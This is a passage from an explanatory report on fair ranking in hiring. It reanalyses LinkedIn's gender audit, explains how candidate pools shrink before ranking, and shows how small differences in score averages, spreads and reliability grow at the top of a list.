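The coin model also treats each pick as independent, although each person picked from a real pool changes the mix of those left. *hyperFA\*IR* (Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by using the hypergeometric distribution instead. The two models give similar answers while the top k is less than about a tenth of the pool, then gradually diverge. The first page of the running example is an eighth of the pool, so the difference is still small. The coin model gives a 19% chance of 5 women or fewer, compared with the exact 18%. Under either model, the page would pass an uncorrected test at the 10% level.

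hyperFA\*IR corrects for repeated checks by shuffling the pool many times and recording the most suspicious position in each shuffle. It then sets the threshold so that no more than 10% of the shuffles fail. For 30 protected people in a pool of 100, with a check at every position, the threshold is 1.59%.

Cartier van Dissel and colleagues tried the test on university students ranked by their grades. In one group of 56, 58% came from poorer backgrounds, and they ranked low enough that only 4.1% of random orders would look as extreme. In another group, women ranked unusually high, and the last woman appeared about 70% of the way down the list. The hypergeometric test flagged this ranking, with a score of 1.7%, but the coin model missed it because it ignores who is left at the bottom. Users can test their own rankings on the team's Complexity Science Hub website, *Ranks of Disparity*.

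A list can pass such a test and still be unbalanced, because on short lists the tests can detect only large gaps. A platform that kept every list just above the minimum would pass each time while always showing fewer women than parity would require. To find a small but steady gap, an auditor needs to combine many searches, as Behzad and colleagues did.

### How much of the audit's gap exceeds chance?

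Luck always pushes MinSkew down, because the measure counts a shortage of either gender. For the running example, multiplying each possible MinSkew by its probability and adding up the results gives the average for a random order, which can then stand beside the audit's averages:

| Top k | Random order, running example | Audit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.199 | −0.360 | −0.161 |
| 50 | −0.119 | −0.278 | −0.159 |
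| 75 | −0.087 | −0.247 | −0.160 |
| 100 | −0.065 | −0.213 | −0.148 |

So in a pool like this one, chance would account for more than half of the audit's figure for the first page and just under a third of its figure for the first 100 places. The difference between the audit's averages and those of a random order hardly changes with depth. Between positions 25 and 100, the audit's averages rise by 0.147, and a random order's would rise by 0.134. A random order would therefore produce nearly all of the narrowing that the auditors took as a sign of re-ranking.

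Hidden and unlabelled candidates could explain about another −0.06, based on the earlier comparison of men's and women's shares. That would leave about −0.10 on the first page, meaning the worse-off gender had roughly 10% fewer places than expected from chance and missing data.

This estimate depends on the pool. With equal numbers of men and women, the random average at position 25 is −0.17. With 15% women it is −0.27, even after excluding the roughly 1% of orders in which no woman appears in the top 25 and the skew is undefined. The average is also slightly more negative in larger pools. With 1,000 people and 30% women, it is −0.21 at position 25 and about −0.09 at position 100. If many of the audit's searches returned few women, chance and hidden candidates together could explain nearly all of the first-page figure. A calculation using the actual make-up of each pool would show whether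 they do.

The auditors' comparison with LinkedIn's −0.011 does little to help judge bias, because a completely random order would also average well below that figure. LinkedIn deliberately made its lists more even than chance would.

For the direction of the gap, the auditors' averages for each gender are more useful. They also shuffled the candidates from all their searches and calculated the same averages for the shuffled lists:

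| First 25 places | Women's shortfall | Men's shortfall | Women's skew | Men's skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position-specific searches | 4.6 points | 1.1 points | −0.144 | +0.040 |
| General searches | 4.3 points | 1.2 points | −0.253 | +0.012 |
| Shuffled lists | 2.7 points | 3.1 points | −0.105 | −0.064 |

Both genders fell short even in the shuffled lists, presumably because of the hidden and unlabelled candidates. Comparing women with men largely removes this effect. In the real lists, women's shortfall was 3 to 3.5 points larger than men's, while in the shuffled lists it was 0.4 points smaller.

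The skews support the same conclusion, although even a fair shuffle gives women a slightly lower average skew than men when there are fewer women. This is because a shortage lowers the logarithm more than an equal surplus raises it, and the smaller group's share varies proportionally more. In the running example, a random order gives average skews of −0.05 for women and −0.01 for men. In the auditors' shuffled lists, the skews for women and men differ by 0.04, much less than the 0.18 and 0.27 in the real lists.

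The excess is modest. If the gap between women's and men's shortfalls is about 4 points larger than chance would produce, women are missing about 2% of the places on the first page, or half of one place out of 25. Rounding down under LinkedIn's own rule could produce an average shortage of that size. By position 100, the excess has grown to about 1.4 places in the position-specific searches, which is more than the rule allows, but has disappeared in the general searches.

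Individual lists deviated much more than the averages did. Women's share of the first page varied from search to search by about 9 percentage points, if the spreads reported with the averages are standard deviations. Randomly ordering the candidates in the running example would produce a variation of 8.6 points. DetGreedy, LinkedIn's published algorithm, would have kept every list within one place, or 4 points, of its target. In their variation, the audited lists look more like random orderings than like DetGreedy's output, although errors in the gender labels would also add some variation.

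The same spread limits what the averages can show. Across around 30 position-specific searches, an uncertainty of 9 points per search becomes an uncertainty of about 1.6 points in the average, nearly as much as the 2-point excess itself. The auditors' stronger evidence is that women fell short in search after search. Chance alone would put women below target on the first page in all 12 of the searches with almost no hidden candidates about once in 3,000 attempts, and in ten or more of the 12 about 2% of the time. The auditors' charts show a less uniform pattern than 12 out of 12, with women's skew as high as +1.5 at some positions in some searches. A real tendency against women on the first page seems likely, but it is a good deal smaller than −0.360 suggests.

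### Sharing places over many searches

One response to the whole-number limit is to seek balance across many lists rather than within each one. For example, women can have a 30% share of position 1 by holding it in three searches out of ten. Two papers from 2018 developed this idea. Behzad and colleagues describe Ashudeep Singh and Thorsten Joachims's framework as giving groups exposure in proportion to their merit over many rankings. Asia Biega and colleagues, whose work Geyik and colleagues discuss, applied similar reasoning to individuals, so that the attention each person receives evens out over time.

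The simplest version shuffles equally suitable candidates before each search. Every position would then have a 30% chance of going to a woman, and exposure would be equal on average. But individual lists would still vary as much as the random orders above, and 2.6% of them would have no woman in the top 10.

A platform can do better by rotating through ten versions of the gender pattern, each with women spaced as evenly as whole numbers allow but starting from a different point. The first woman appears at position 1 in three versions, at position 2 in three, at position 3 in three and at position 4 in one. If the later women are spaced correctly, every position goes to a woman in exactly three of the ten versions, and the first page has 7 women in five versions and 8 in the other five. Each list stays within one place of its target, and the rounding gap disappears over ten searches. When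 women score lower, DetGreedy always uses the version in which the first woman appears at position 4.

Whole numbers make some imbalance unavoidable in one list, but they don't explain a lasting gap across many lists. The remaining objections to rotation are practical. An employer filling one job may make only one search, and a candidate who was on page two for that job gains nothing from being on page one for another. Rotation works best for common searches, where the lists are similar and the jobs are about equally attractive. It also sometimes places a lower-scoring person above a higher-scoring one.

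At LinkedIn, Geyik and colleagues judged Singh and Joachims's method too slow for live search because the number of variables it solves for grows with the square of the number of candidates. A pool of 1,000 candidates needs a million variables. They also wanted recruiters to see the same gender balance in the top results as in the whole pool in every search. The ten-version rotation needs very little computation and would nearly meet that goal, since each page would be at most one place off the pool's balance.

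Behzad and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Siddartha Devic and others, which found that large fluctuations between rankings can also hurt disadvantaged groups, even when their total exposure is equal. Women in the audit already dropped out of the first 25 places faster than men, so a platform that rotated its lists would need to check how often each candidate appears and for how long.

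## How does the make-up of the candidate pool limit the top of the list?

Ranking software can only reorder the people a search retrieves, so it cannot add someone who never joined the platform, did not apply, or left out a keyword the recruiter typed. A list can therefore match the gender mix of its pool exactly and still have a far smaller share of women than the workforce the employer hopes to hire from.

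### How a group's share shrinks before ranking

Suppose an occupation has 10,000 women and 10,000 men, all equally suited to a job. An employer advertises on a platform, filters the applicants by keyword and location, and ranks those who remain. The invented numbers below lead to the pool of 60 women and 140 men in the running example:

| Stage | Women | Men | Women's share | Women's rate of passing ÷ men's |
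|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour force | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% | |
| Platform members | 6,500 | 8,000 | 45% | 0.81 |
| Applicants | 660 | 1,000 | 40% | 0.81 |
| Keyword matches | 133 | 250 | 35% | 0.81 |
| Ranked pool, after the location filter | 60 | 140 | 30% | 0.81 |

Every step passes the four-fifths rule of thumb, so an auditor who checked one step at a time would see no warning sign. But the ratios multiply, and after four steps a woman's chance of being in the pool is 0.43 times a man's. A recruiter search such as LinkedIn's has no application step, but the other steps work the same way.

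A first page with 7 or 8 women would match this pool, while matching the labour force would take 12 or 13. Because skew is a logarithm, the part of the gap that arises before ranking and the part that arises in the ranking add up:

ln(top share ÷ labour-force share) = ln(top share ÷ pool share) + ln(pool share ÷ labour-force share)

For the page with 5 women, this gives −0.92 = −0.41 − 0.51, so more than half of the gap existed before the software scored anyone.

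In practice, a group's share doesn't always shrink at every step. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) covers about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies at Barcelona's public employment agency from 2017 to 2022. Women made up 47.6% of the local labour force and 51.5% of the agency's candidates. But people aged 55 and over, who were 15.6% of the labour force, did not appear in the records at any stage. Possible reasons include low registration, employers' requirements and a cut-off in the data. The agency's search software also lets staff filter candidates by age and sex, and nobody records when they do.

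Women's share shrank in some occupations. In real estate and architecture, it was about 26 percentage points lower on the platform than in the labour market. It then fell from 27.0% of candidates matched to vacancies to 14.6% of those shortlisted. In 15 of the 20 sectors, however, women's share did not change significantly between matching and shortlisting, and in healthcare it rose by 4.9 points. The agency keeps no record of who its searches leave out, so the audit could not measure how many women the keywords removed.

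### Which baseline should a list match?

The LinkedIn audit shows how much the baseline matters. For general searches such as "civil engineer", Behzad and colleagues had only the first 200 results, so they used two substitutes for each group's share of the candidate pool: its share of those 200 people, and its share of the occupation nationally according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS).

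For gender, both baselines gave similar patterns, but the gaps were much larger against the BLS figures. For race, neither white nor non-white candidates were consistently under-represented relative to the first 200 results. White candidates were under-represented in nearly every search relative to the BLS figures, however, and the gap remained large far down the list.

A gap that persists far down the list probably comes from the pool or the baseline, since a gap caused only by the ranking order shrinks as you go down the list. The BLS figures cover the whole country, while the searches covered the New York area, which has a smaller white share. The BLS also counts white Hispanic workers as white in its standard occupation tables, but the auditors' category excludes them. Unless the auditors adjusted for this, their baseline for white candidates was too high.

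The first 200 results are an imperfect baseline too, because the ranking affects who is among them. Suppose 2,000 people match a search and 40% are women, but women make up only 30% of the first 200 results and 7 of the 25 on the first page. The first page then has a skew of −0.07 against the first 200 and −0.36 against the whole pool.

A group's share of the candidate pool is the right baseline for judging the order of a list. Its share of the labour force is better for judging the whole process, provided that the figure covers the right place, occupation and level of experience. A platform that compares its lists only with the pool can truthfully call them balanced even when they include few women.

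Using pool share as the target can also move individual candidates down the list because other members of their group are absent from the pool. Saxena, Fletcher and Pechenizkiy (2021), in *How Fair is Fairness-aware Representative Ranking and Methods for Fair Ranking*, give an example with 15 eligible people, ten from one group and five from another. If all 15 are on the platform, a proportional list puts the smaller group's two best candidates in positions 2 and 5. If only those two from the smaller group have joined, their group's share of the pool drops from a third to a sixth. The better one then moves down to position 4, and the other falls out of the top six.

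Saxena and colleagues propose using the group's share of all eligible people as the target instead. But they acknowledge that platforms often don't know this share, and that it is hard to estimate for a narrow job description.

### What decides who is in the pool?

Platform membership already differs by group. *Bridging the Divide* (2025), a review of gender gaps in data science and AI, cites research on LinkedIn that found women were under-represented among members in software, manufacturing and finance, and among older members, but over-represented in healthcare and education.

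Men and women also apply for different jobs. *The Gender Application Gap* (Fluchtmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2023) used records of applications by everyone receiving unemployment insurance in Denmark. Even among people with similar observable characteristics, there were large differences in the types of jobs men and women applied for. These differences could explain more than 70% of the gender wage gap that remained after accounting for those characteristics.

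A popular explanation is that men apply when they meet 60% of the requirements and women only when they meet all of them. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Gender differences in response to requirements in job adverts* (2022) traces this claim to an internal Hewlett Packard report with no quantitative data to support it. Better evidence comes from what people do on job sites:

- On the job site JobLeads, women clicked on jobs at 99% of the rate that men did, according to BenefitsPRO (2026). But among users who clicked on at least one job, 94% of men and only 81% of women went on to apply for something. If equal numbers of men and women clicked, women would be 46% of those who applied. These are the company's own figures for about 880,000 American users, and HRreview reports that it inferred gender from names.
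- *The Broken Rung* (2024), a study of applications within a company, found that women were 17.9% less likely than men to apply for promotions, even among employees who had applied for some position in the same quarter. They were not less likely to apply for moves at the same level, so a general reluctance to apply does not explain the difference.
- A study of 700,000 applications on an online marketplace for contract work, described by Knowledge at Wharton, found that women rejected for programming jobs were less likely to reapply than rejected men. In writing and translation there was no such difference. The data end in 2012, but they suggest that rejections in one round can reduce the number of women in the next.

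Recruiters' choices can affect the candidate pool before anyone applies. *Setting Gendered Expectations* examined recruiters' contacts with more than 166,000 people who had expressed interest in an online course in business analytics. The recruiters were less likely to initiate contact with women than with men, and looked for additional signs of quality in women before doing so.

A recruiter's keywords narrow the pool further. One of the LinkedIn audit's searches for a software engineer required Python, Java and C++, a postgraduate degree, and several terms for cloud computing and system design. It returned 166 people. Another search, for a creative director, excluded profiles containing words such as "freelance" and "assistant", which could remove an experienced director who had once freelanced or worked as an assistant.

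Such requirements penalise people who leave things out of their profiles. Murciano-Goroff (2021), in *Missing Women in Tech*, compared the skills that software engineers listed on a recruiting platform with the code they had published. Among engineers who had used a programming language, women were 11.07% less likely than men to list it. In a search that requires three languages, women with the right experience would match at about 70% (0.89³) of men's rate if each omission were independent, or nearer 89% if people tended to list all three or none. A search engine that also reads job histories might find some of the missing skills.

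Personal connections affect who appears in a search with a distance limit, such as the three steps in Recruiter Lite. *Gender Gaps in Online Social Connectivity, Promotion and Relocation Reports on LinkedIn* (2023) cites a study of an IT conference at which women met 42% fewer new contacts than men and added 25% fewer LinkedIn connections. Having fewer connections makes a person less likely to appear in such a search, though probably by less than 25%, since one well-connected contact can bring someone within three steps. Employee referrals also depend on personal connections, so a mostly male staff may refer mostly men.

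### How pooled figures hid gaps in four million applications

Many employers also screen applicants with software first, and the people it recommends become the recruiter's pool. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied records from one supplier of this software, pymetrics, covering 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could remove confidential information from the study but could not block its publication.

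Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5, on average 58.2% of the applicants for a position. The researchers treated the others as rejected, because positions drew an average of 2,404 applications and employers were unlikely to look at people without a recommendation.

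Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest selection-rate ratio, between Black and white applicants, was 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published similar pooled results and found no cause for concern.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's selection-rate ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant, after a correction for testing so many positions:

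| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) |
| Applications that went to those positions | 39,986 (25.87%) | 115,317 (14.74%) |
| People who applied to at least one of them | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Recommendations missing, compared with the most-recommended group | 11,513 | 29,320 |

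Without the correction, the number of positions rose to 136 for Black applicants and 75 for Asian applicants. Adverse impact was rare for other groups. With the correction, it affected Hispanic applicants in six positions, white applicants in four, women in 17 and men in one.

The 25.87% figure is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to positions with adverse impact, and many of those applications still received a recommendation. The missing recommendations equal 7.45% of all applications from Black applicants and 3.75% of those from Asian applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, gives 26% as the share of Black applicants, but that share was about 31%.

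Pooling hides gaps when they run in opposite directions in different jobs. It can also create a gap that exists in none of them, as these invented figures show:

| | Women selected | Men selected | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pooling hides a gap** | | | |
| Warehouse job | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Finance job | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both jobs together | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.00 |
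| **Pooling creates a gap** | | | |
| Competitive job | 30 of 150 | 10 of 50 | 1.00 |
| Less competitive job | 30 of 50 | 90 of 150 | 1.00 |
| Both jobs together | 60 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 0.60 |

In the lower half, each employer selects men and women at the same rate. Women do worse overall because most of them apply to the employer that accepts 20% of applicants, while most men apply to the one that accepts 60%. Differences in where men and women apply, like those in Denmark, could therefore make a fair screen look biased or hide real bias.

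The Barcelona agency is a real example of overall figures hiding gaps. Women were 51.5% of its registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But for full-time jobs, Galdón-Clavell found that 9.00% of women and 11.87% of men reached the shortlist, a ratio of 0.76. For part-time jobs, women did slightly better than men. The hiring figures are probably incomplete, because the agency does not systematically collect results from employers.

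Testing each job separately makes the results less certain because each test covers fewer applicants. Bommasani and colleagues excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race, and about 60% of all applicants had not reported it. They expect to have missed some adverse impact as a result. But HR Dive reports that Bana had expected the software to be an example of best practice because of the company's published audits, which suggests how reassuring a pooled result can be. New York City requires yearly bias audits of hiring software, and its official example of the calculation also appears to combine data across positions and employers.

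The study has other limits. It covers one supplier, whose games differ from the résumé searches that recruiters use. The researchers had no independent measure of who would have done the job well and did not know how employers used the recommendations. Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it does not by itself make a screen illegal.

### The same people can be missing from many pools

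Bommasani and colleagues also examined whether a person rejected for one position was likely to be rejected for others. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% received no recommendations, as did 4% of those who applied for ten. Both rates were higher than would be expected if the decisions were independent. In an earlier experiment, other researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies and found that rejections closely matched the pattern expected from independent decisions.

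One reason is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so similar models would judge the same results again. Also, 42 models served positions at more than one employer. But the researchers could not rule out that some applicants were weaker candidates for all the jobs they chose.

To find out whether applying more widely would help, the team asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through its models. Each of the 939 people with usable results received a recommendation from at least 52 of the 495 models. However, when the researchers simulated applications only to positions linked by shared applicants, people needed 25 applications to reduce their chance of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

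This weakens the case for rotating places over many searches, because rotation doesn't help someone if similar screens exclude them from every search.

### When a group runs out

If a pool contains m members of a group, the top k places can include at most m of them, so the group's share of those places cannot exceed m ÷ k. A target equal to the group's share of the pool never exceeds this limit, but a fixed quota above that share does if the platform applies it far enough down the list.

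In the running example, a quota of 50% women is easy to meet on the first page, which needs only 12 or 13 of the 60 women. If every second place goes to a woman, the last woman appears at about position 120, and the remaining 80 places all go to men. In general, if a group makes up a share p of the pool and its quota is q, the group runs out after a fraction p ÷ q of the list. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues point out that the lower positions then all go to one group, which matters if employers use them as a waiting list.

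In a small pool, the limit can affect the first page. Suppose a search returns 80 people, close to the size of the smallest pools in the LinkedIn audit, and six belong to an ethnic minority. Even if all six come first, they fill only 24% of a 25-person page. The ranking can't meet a 30% quota, which, rounded down, requires seven minority candidates by position 24. The number of minority candidates in such a small pool also varies by chance from search to search.

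The limit is mathematically fixed for a given pool, but the pool can change. Wider recruiting or a less restrictive search can bring in more members of a minority group. A recruiter who requires three programming languages when the job needs only one may be excluding people who would have been near the top of the list.

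## Why do small differences between score distributions grow at the top?

Once a search has fixed the candidate pool, the scores determine the ranking. Two groups can have almost completely overlapping scores and still hold very unequal shares of the top positions. A small difference in average score produces a large relative difference in the groups' representation among the highest scorers. A small difference in spread has the same effect, even when the averages are equal.

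### A small shift in a bell curve

Suppose that men's and women's scores both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same standard deviation, but women's average is d standard deviations lower. When d is 0.2, the two curves are hard to tell apart by eye, and 42% of women score above the average man.

Measure scores in standard deviations from men's average, and let Φ(x) be the fraction of a standard normal distribution below x. If the system selects everyone above a cut-off t, then

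selection-rate ratio = (1 − Φ(t + d)) ÷ (1 − Φ(t))

The ratio falls as the cut-off rises:

| Share of men selected | Ratio if d = 0.2 | Ratio if d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 25% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 5% | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.17 |

These ratios don't depend on women's share of the pool. They fall at higher scores because a bell curve's height shrinks by a larger proportion with each step away from its average. In a pool with equal numbers of men and women, the number of women per man at score t is e^(−dt − d²/2). With d = 0.2, there are 98 women for every 100 men at men's average score, 80 at one standard deviation above it, 66 at two and 54 at three.

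In the running example of 60 women and 140 men, a difference of 0.2 would on average put about 5.9 women on the first page, compared with 7.5 at parity, and 26.7 in the first 100 places, compared with 30. The selection-rate ratio is 0.71 for the first page and 0.85 for the first 100, so the same scores fail the four-fifths rule of thumb on the first page but pass it over the first 100 places.

A much smaller difference than this would produce the gap in the LinkedIn audit, which was about half a place on the first page after allowing for chance. In the running example, 0.06 standard deviations would be enough. The auditors never saw LinkedIn's scores, so they could not check whether such a difference existed.

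Whether the ratio between the groups grows towards the top depends on the shape of the score distributions. If the number of candidates fell by a constant percentage with each extra point, a shift in the average would give the same ratio at every cut-off. With a fatter tail, the ratio would move back towards 1 at higher cut-offs. Converting scores to a 0-to-1 scale doesn't affect the ratio as long as the candidates stay in the same order.

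### Equal averages are not enough

Now suppose that men and women have the same average, but the standard deviation is 0.9 for women's scores and 1 for men's. A cut-off at the average selects half of each group. A cut-off that selects 10% of men selects women at 0.77 times the men's rate, and one that selects 1% of men selects women at 0.49 times the men's rate. There are also fewer women at the very bottom, but that doesn't affect who is selected.

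Spread can even outweigh a higher average. Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance*, give a formula for the point at which the advantage changes sides. The group with the wider spread has the higher selection rate whenever the system selects a smaller fraction of candidates than

Φ(difference in averages ÷ difference in standard deviations)

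with both differences taken as the wider group minus the narrower one. If women's average is 0.1 higher and their standard deviation is 0.9, this gives Φ(−1), or 16%. Women do better on lists that include more than 16% of the pool, and men do better on shorter ones.

Such differences in spread appear in some test results, but their cause is disputed. Emelianov and colleagues note that wider variation in scores might mean either that the candidates vary more or that the test measures them less precisely, and that the scores alone can't show which.

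### When the system knows less about one group

A score usually reflects both real differences between candidates and noise, and its reliability is the fraction of its variance that comes from the real differences. Reliability can be lower for one group because its members' profiles contain less information, as with the female engineers who left out programming languages they had used. It can also be lower because an employer has seen fewer members of that group. Emelianov and colleagues give the example of top executives in France, where only one woman led any of the 40 largest listed companies between 2016 and 2020.

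What this does to the ranking depends on how the system handles the noise. A system that tries to predict each person's qualifications as accurately as possible should pull uncertain scores towards the group's average:

best guess = reliability × score + (1 − reliability) × group average

Suppose the average score is 50 and two candidates each score 80. The best guess of a candidate's real qualifications is 74 if the score's reliability is 0.8, and 68 if it is 0.6. Best guesses for the group with less reliable scores therefore stay closer to the average, and few reach the top. If reliability is 0.6 for women and 0.8 for men, and their real qualifications are identical, women's selection rate is 0.69 times men's when the system selects 10% of men, and 0.36 times men's when it selects 1%. The economist Edmund Phelps used this mechanism in 1972 to explain racial differences in wages.

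Ranking by raw scores has the opposite effect, because noise spreads out the less-known group's scores and puts some of its members at the top by luck. With the same reliabilities, a cut-off that selects 10% of men selects 13% of women, and one that selects 1% of men selects 2.2% of women.

These are the results for the first page of the running example, if men and women are equally qualified:

| How the system chooses 25 people | Women, on average | Average qualifications, in standard deviations above the pool's average |
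|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 8.9 | 1.40 |
| Best guesses, with equal rates for men and women | 7.5 | 1.41 |
| Best guesses | 6.1 | 1.42 |

Emelianov and colleagues prove that this order holds generally. When the groups are equally qualified and no score is biased, equal selection rates give a better-qualified selection than raw scores do, unless the system selects exactly half of the candidates. Equal rates can't do better than best guesses, which already make full use of the information, but the resulting loss in quality has an upper limit. For the first page here, the limit is about 4%, and the actual loss is 0.3%. Unequal information can leave women more than one place short of parity even though closing the gap would barely lower the quality of the selection.

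They also tested cases that break their assumptions. In simulations of 10,000 candidates, where one group's scores were far noisier and qualifications did not follow a bell curve, selecting from each group at equal rates did up to 60% better than selecting by raw score, and never more than 0.1% worse. They then added artificial noise to the marks of 384,977 people who sat the 2009 entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes, treating the original marks as true quality. When women's marks had much more noise than men's, equal rates raised the average true mark of a small selection by up to about 20% compared with choosing the highest noisy marks. When the noise was the same for both, equal rates lowered that average by about 2%, because more men had very high true marks.

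A machine-learned ranking model probably behaves more like the best-guess system, because developers train it to predict outcomes. It may behave this way even without knowing anyone's gender. If sparse profiles have predicted past outcomes poorly, the model can learn to give everyone with a sparse profile a middling score.

### Calibrated predictions that shut a group out

*Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (Rastogi and Joachims, 2024) uses an invented example to show how strongly unequal information can affect a ranking. A college has 500 places and 12,000 applicants, and a model predicts whether staff would judge each applicant to be qualified. Among the 10,000 majority applicants, it gives 1,000 a probability of 0.9 and the rest 0.01. It has little information about the 2,000 minority applicants and gives each of them 0.1.

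The predictions are perfectly calibrated, and about 10% of each group is qualified. But if staff read the applications from the highest predicted probability to the lowest, they fill all 500 places before they reach anyone from the minority.

Rastogi and Joachims propose that at every position, the list should include the same fraction of each group's expected number of qualified candidates. This is the equal-opportunity rule, applied to probabilities. Their algorithm sorts each group by probability, then repeatedly takes the next person from whichever group keeps the two fractions closest. The following table works out what different orders would mean for the college:

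| Order of reading | Applications read | Majority students admitted | Minority students admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability first | 556 | 500 | 0 |
| Proportional to group size | 652 | 489 | 11 |
| Equal fraction of the qualified | 1,302 | 416 | 84 |

Proportional re-ranking, the kind LinkedIn described in 2019, barely helps here. It gives the minority one in six places on the reading list, but the majority applicants on that list are nine times as likely to be qualified as the minority applicants. The equal-opportunity order does much better but requires more than twice as much reading. The extra reading may be reasonable for a college, but a recruiter who reads only one page will find fewer suitable people in this order.

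In 100 simulations with about 30 candidates in each group, Rastogi and Joachims added up the gap between the two groups' fractions over all positions. When information about the two groups was very unequal, the total was 15.4 for the highest-probability order, 11.1 for proportional representation, 6.0 for a random order and 1.1 for their method. On their measure of how quickly a list reaches qualified people, their method kept 86% of the highest-probability order's advantage over a random order. When information about the two groups was nearly equal, their method kept almost all of that advantage, and the totals for the highest-probability and proportional orders fell to about 2.5.

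Their method also kept the gap near zero when they used census records from Alabama and New York to predict who earned more than $50,000, first with two racial groups and then with four. An audit of Amazon's product search suggested that the search results might favour the company's own brands, but the researchers did not have Amazon's model and do not treat this as proof.

The method needs probabilities that are calibrated within each group. It also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes and that each candidate belongs to a single group. As a side benefit, reviewers see more people from the less-known group, which provides data for improving the model.

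### Score differences in common selection methods

Personnel psychologists have measured group differences in hiring tests for decades, mostly between Black and white Americans. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, list such differences alongside each method's validity, its correlation with job performance. A positive d means that white people scored higher on average. The last two columns below apply the bell-curve formula to these values:

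| Method | Validity | Black–white d | Ratio if half of white applicants pass | Ratio if 10% pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Work sample test | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| Integrity test | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
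| Years of job experience | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, pass the four-fifths rule of thumb when half of white applicants get through but fail it when 10% do. Years of experience, a standard filter in recruiter searches, differs fairly widely between groups and is almost unrelated to performance.

The psychologists' main revision is to the validity of ability tests, which an influential 1998 review put at 0.51. People already in a job have usually been screened, so their scores vary less than applicants' scores, and this can hide part of the link between test scores and performance. Earlier researchers corrected for this using figures from studies of applicants. But about 80% of the studies covered current employees, for whom Sackett and colleagues argue that the right correction is usually small. Critics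 reply that it can sometimes be large, which Sackett and colleagues accept but think is rare. More recent evidence also supports a lower estimate, with a validity of only 0.23 across 113 studies from this century.

If ability tests predict job performance less well than employers believed, the large score differences between groups on these tests are harder to justify. Berry, Lievens and colleagues found in *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix* that a combination of selection methods generally predicts performance about as well without ability tests as with them.

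A test with low validity can also show a much larger difference between groups than there is in their performance. If the same line relates scores to performance in both groups, a difference of 0.79 on a test with a validity of 0.23 predicts a difference in performance of only about 0.18. With a cutoff that admits 10% of white applicants, selecting by actual performance would then give a ratio of 0.72, compared with 0.19 when selecting by the test. Turning the test scores into predictions of performance would not raise the ratio, because the candidates would stay in the same order.

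The d values are uncertain. Some come from applicants, and others from employees, mixed groups or studies that don't specify whom they tested. The job-knowledge figure comes from current employees. This matters because earlier screening makes groups look more alike. In *Prior Selection Causes Biased Estimates of Standardized Ethnic Group Differences*, Roth, Bobko and colleagues (2001) found that testing only people who have passed an earlier screen biases the measured difference. For example, if two groups differ by 0.79 on a test and an employer keeps only those who score above the higher-scoring group's average, the difference among those who remain is about 0.4. Bobko and Roth (2013) write that this and similar distortions have caused confusion about the correct values in research and practice.

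### What causes these differences?

A d value describes the score gap among the people who took a test, but does not explain its cause. Dahlke and Sackett (2017), in *The relationship between cognitive-ability saturation and subgroup mean differences*, found that group differences tend to be larger when a method's scores track cognitive ability more closely, with a correlation of 0.84 for Black–white differences and 0.95 for Hispanic–white ones. These correlations help predict which methods will show large gaps, but not why the gaps exist. Unequal schooling, income and access to preparation can create real differences in current skills, and a test can also reward knowledge or habits that the job does not require.

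Researchers usually look for bias by comparing people's test scores with how well they later do the job. Personnel psychologists have generally found that tests do not underestimate minority employees' later performance, and if anything slightly overestimate it. Many take this as evidence that the tests are fair.

The performance ratings may be biased too. *Ethnic group differences in measures of job performance* (Roth, Huffcutt and Bobko, 2003) compared supervisors' judgments with objective measures and found very similar Black–white differences on both, so biased ratings are less likely to be the whole explanation. But an objective measure such as sales can also depend on who gets the best assignments.

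The other objection is mathematical. Suppose a test has a reliability of 0.8 in two groups whose average real abilities differ by 0.5 standard deviations. The best guess of a candidate's ability lies between their score and their group's average, so at the same score, members of the lower group will on average do worse by 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1 standard deviations. An unbiased but noisy test therefore overestimates that group. Even if the test also understated every member of the group by 0.1 standard deviations, it would still appear to overestimate them slightly. So the usual finding does not rule out a modest bias against the lower-scoring group.

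### Telling the causes apart

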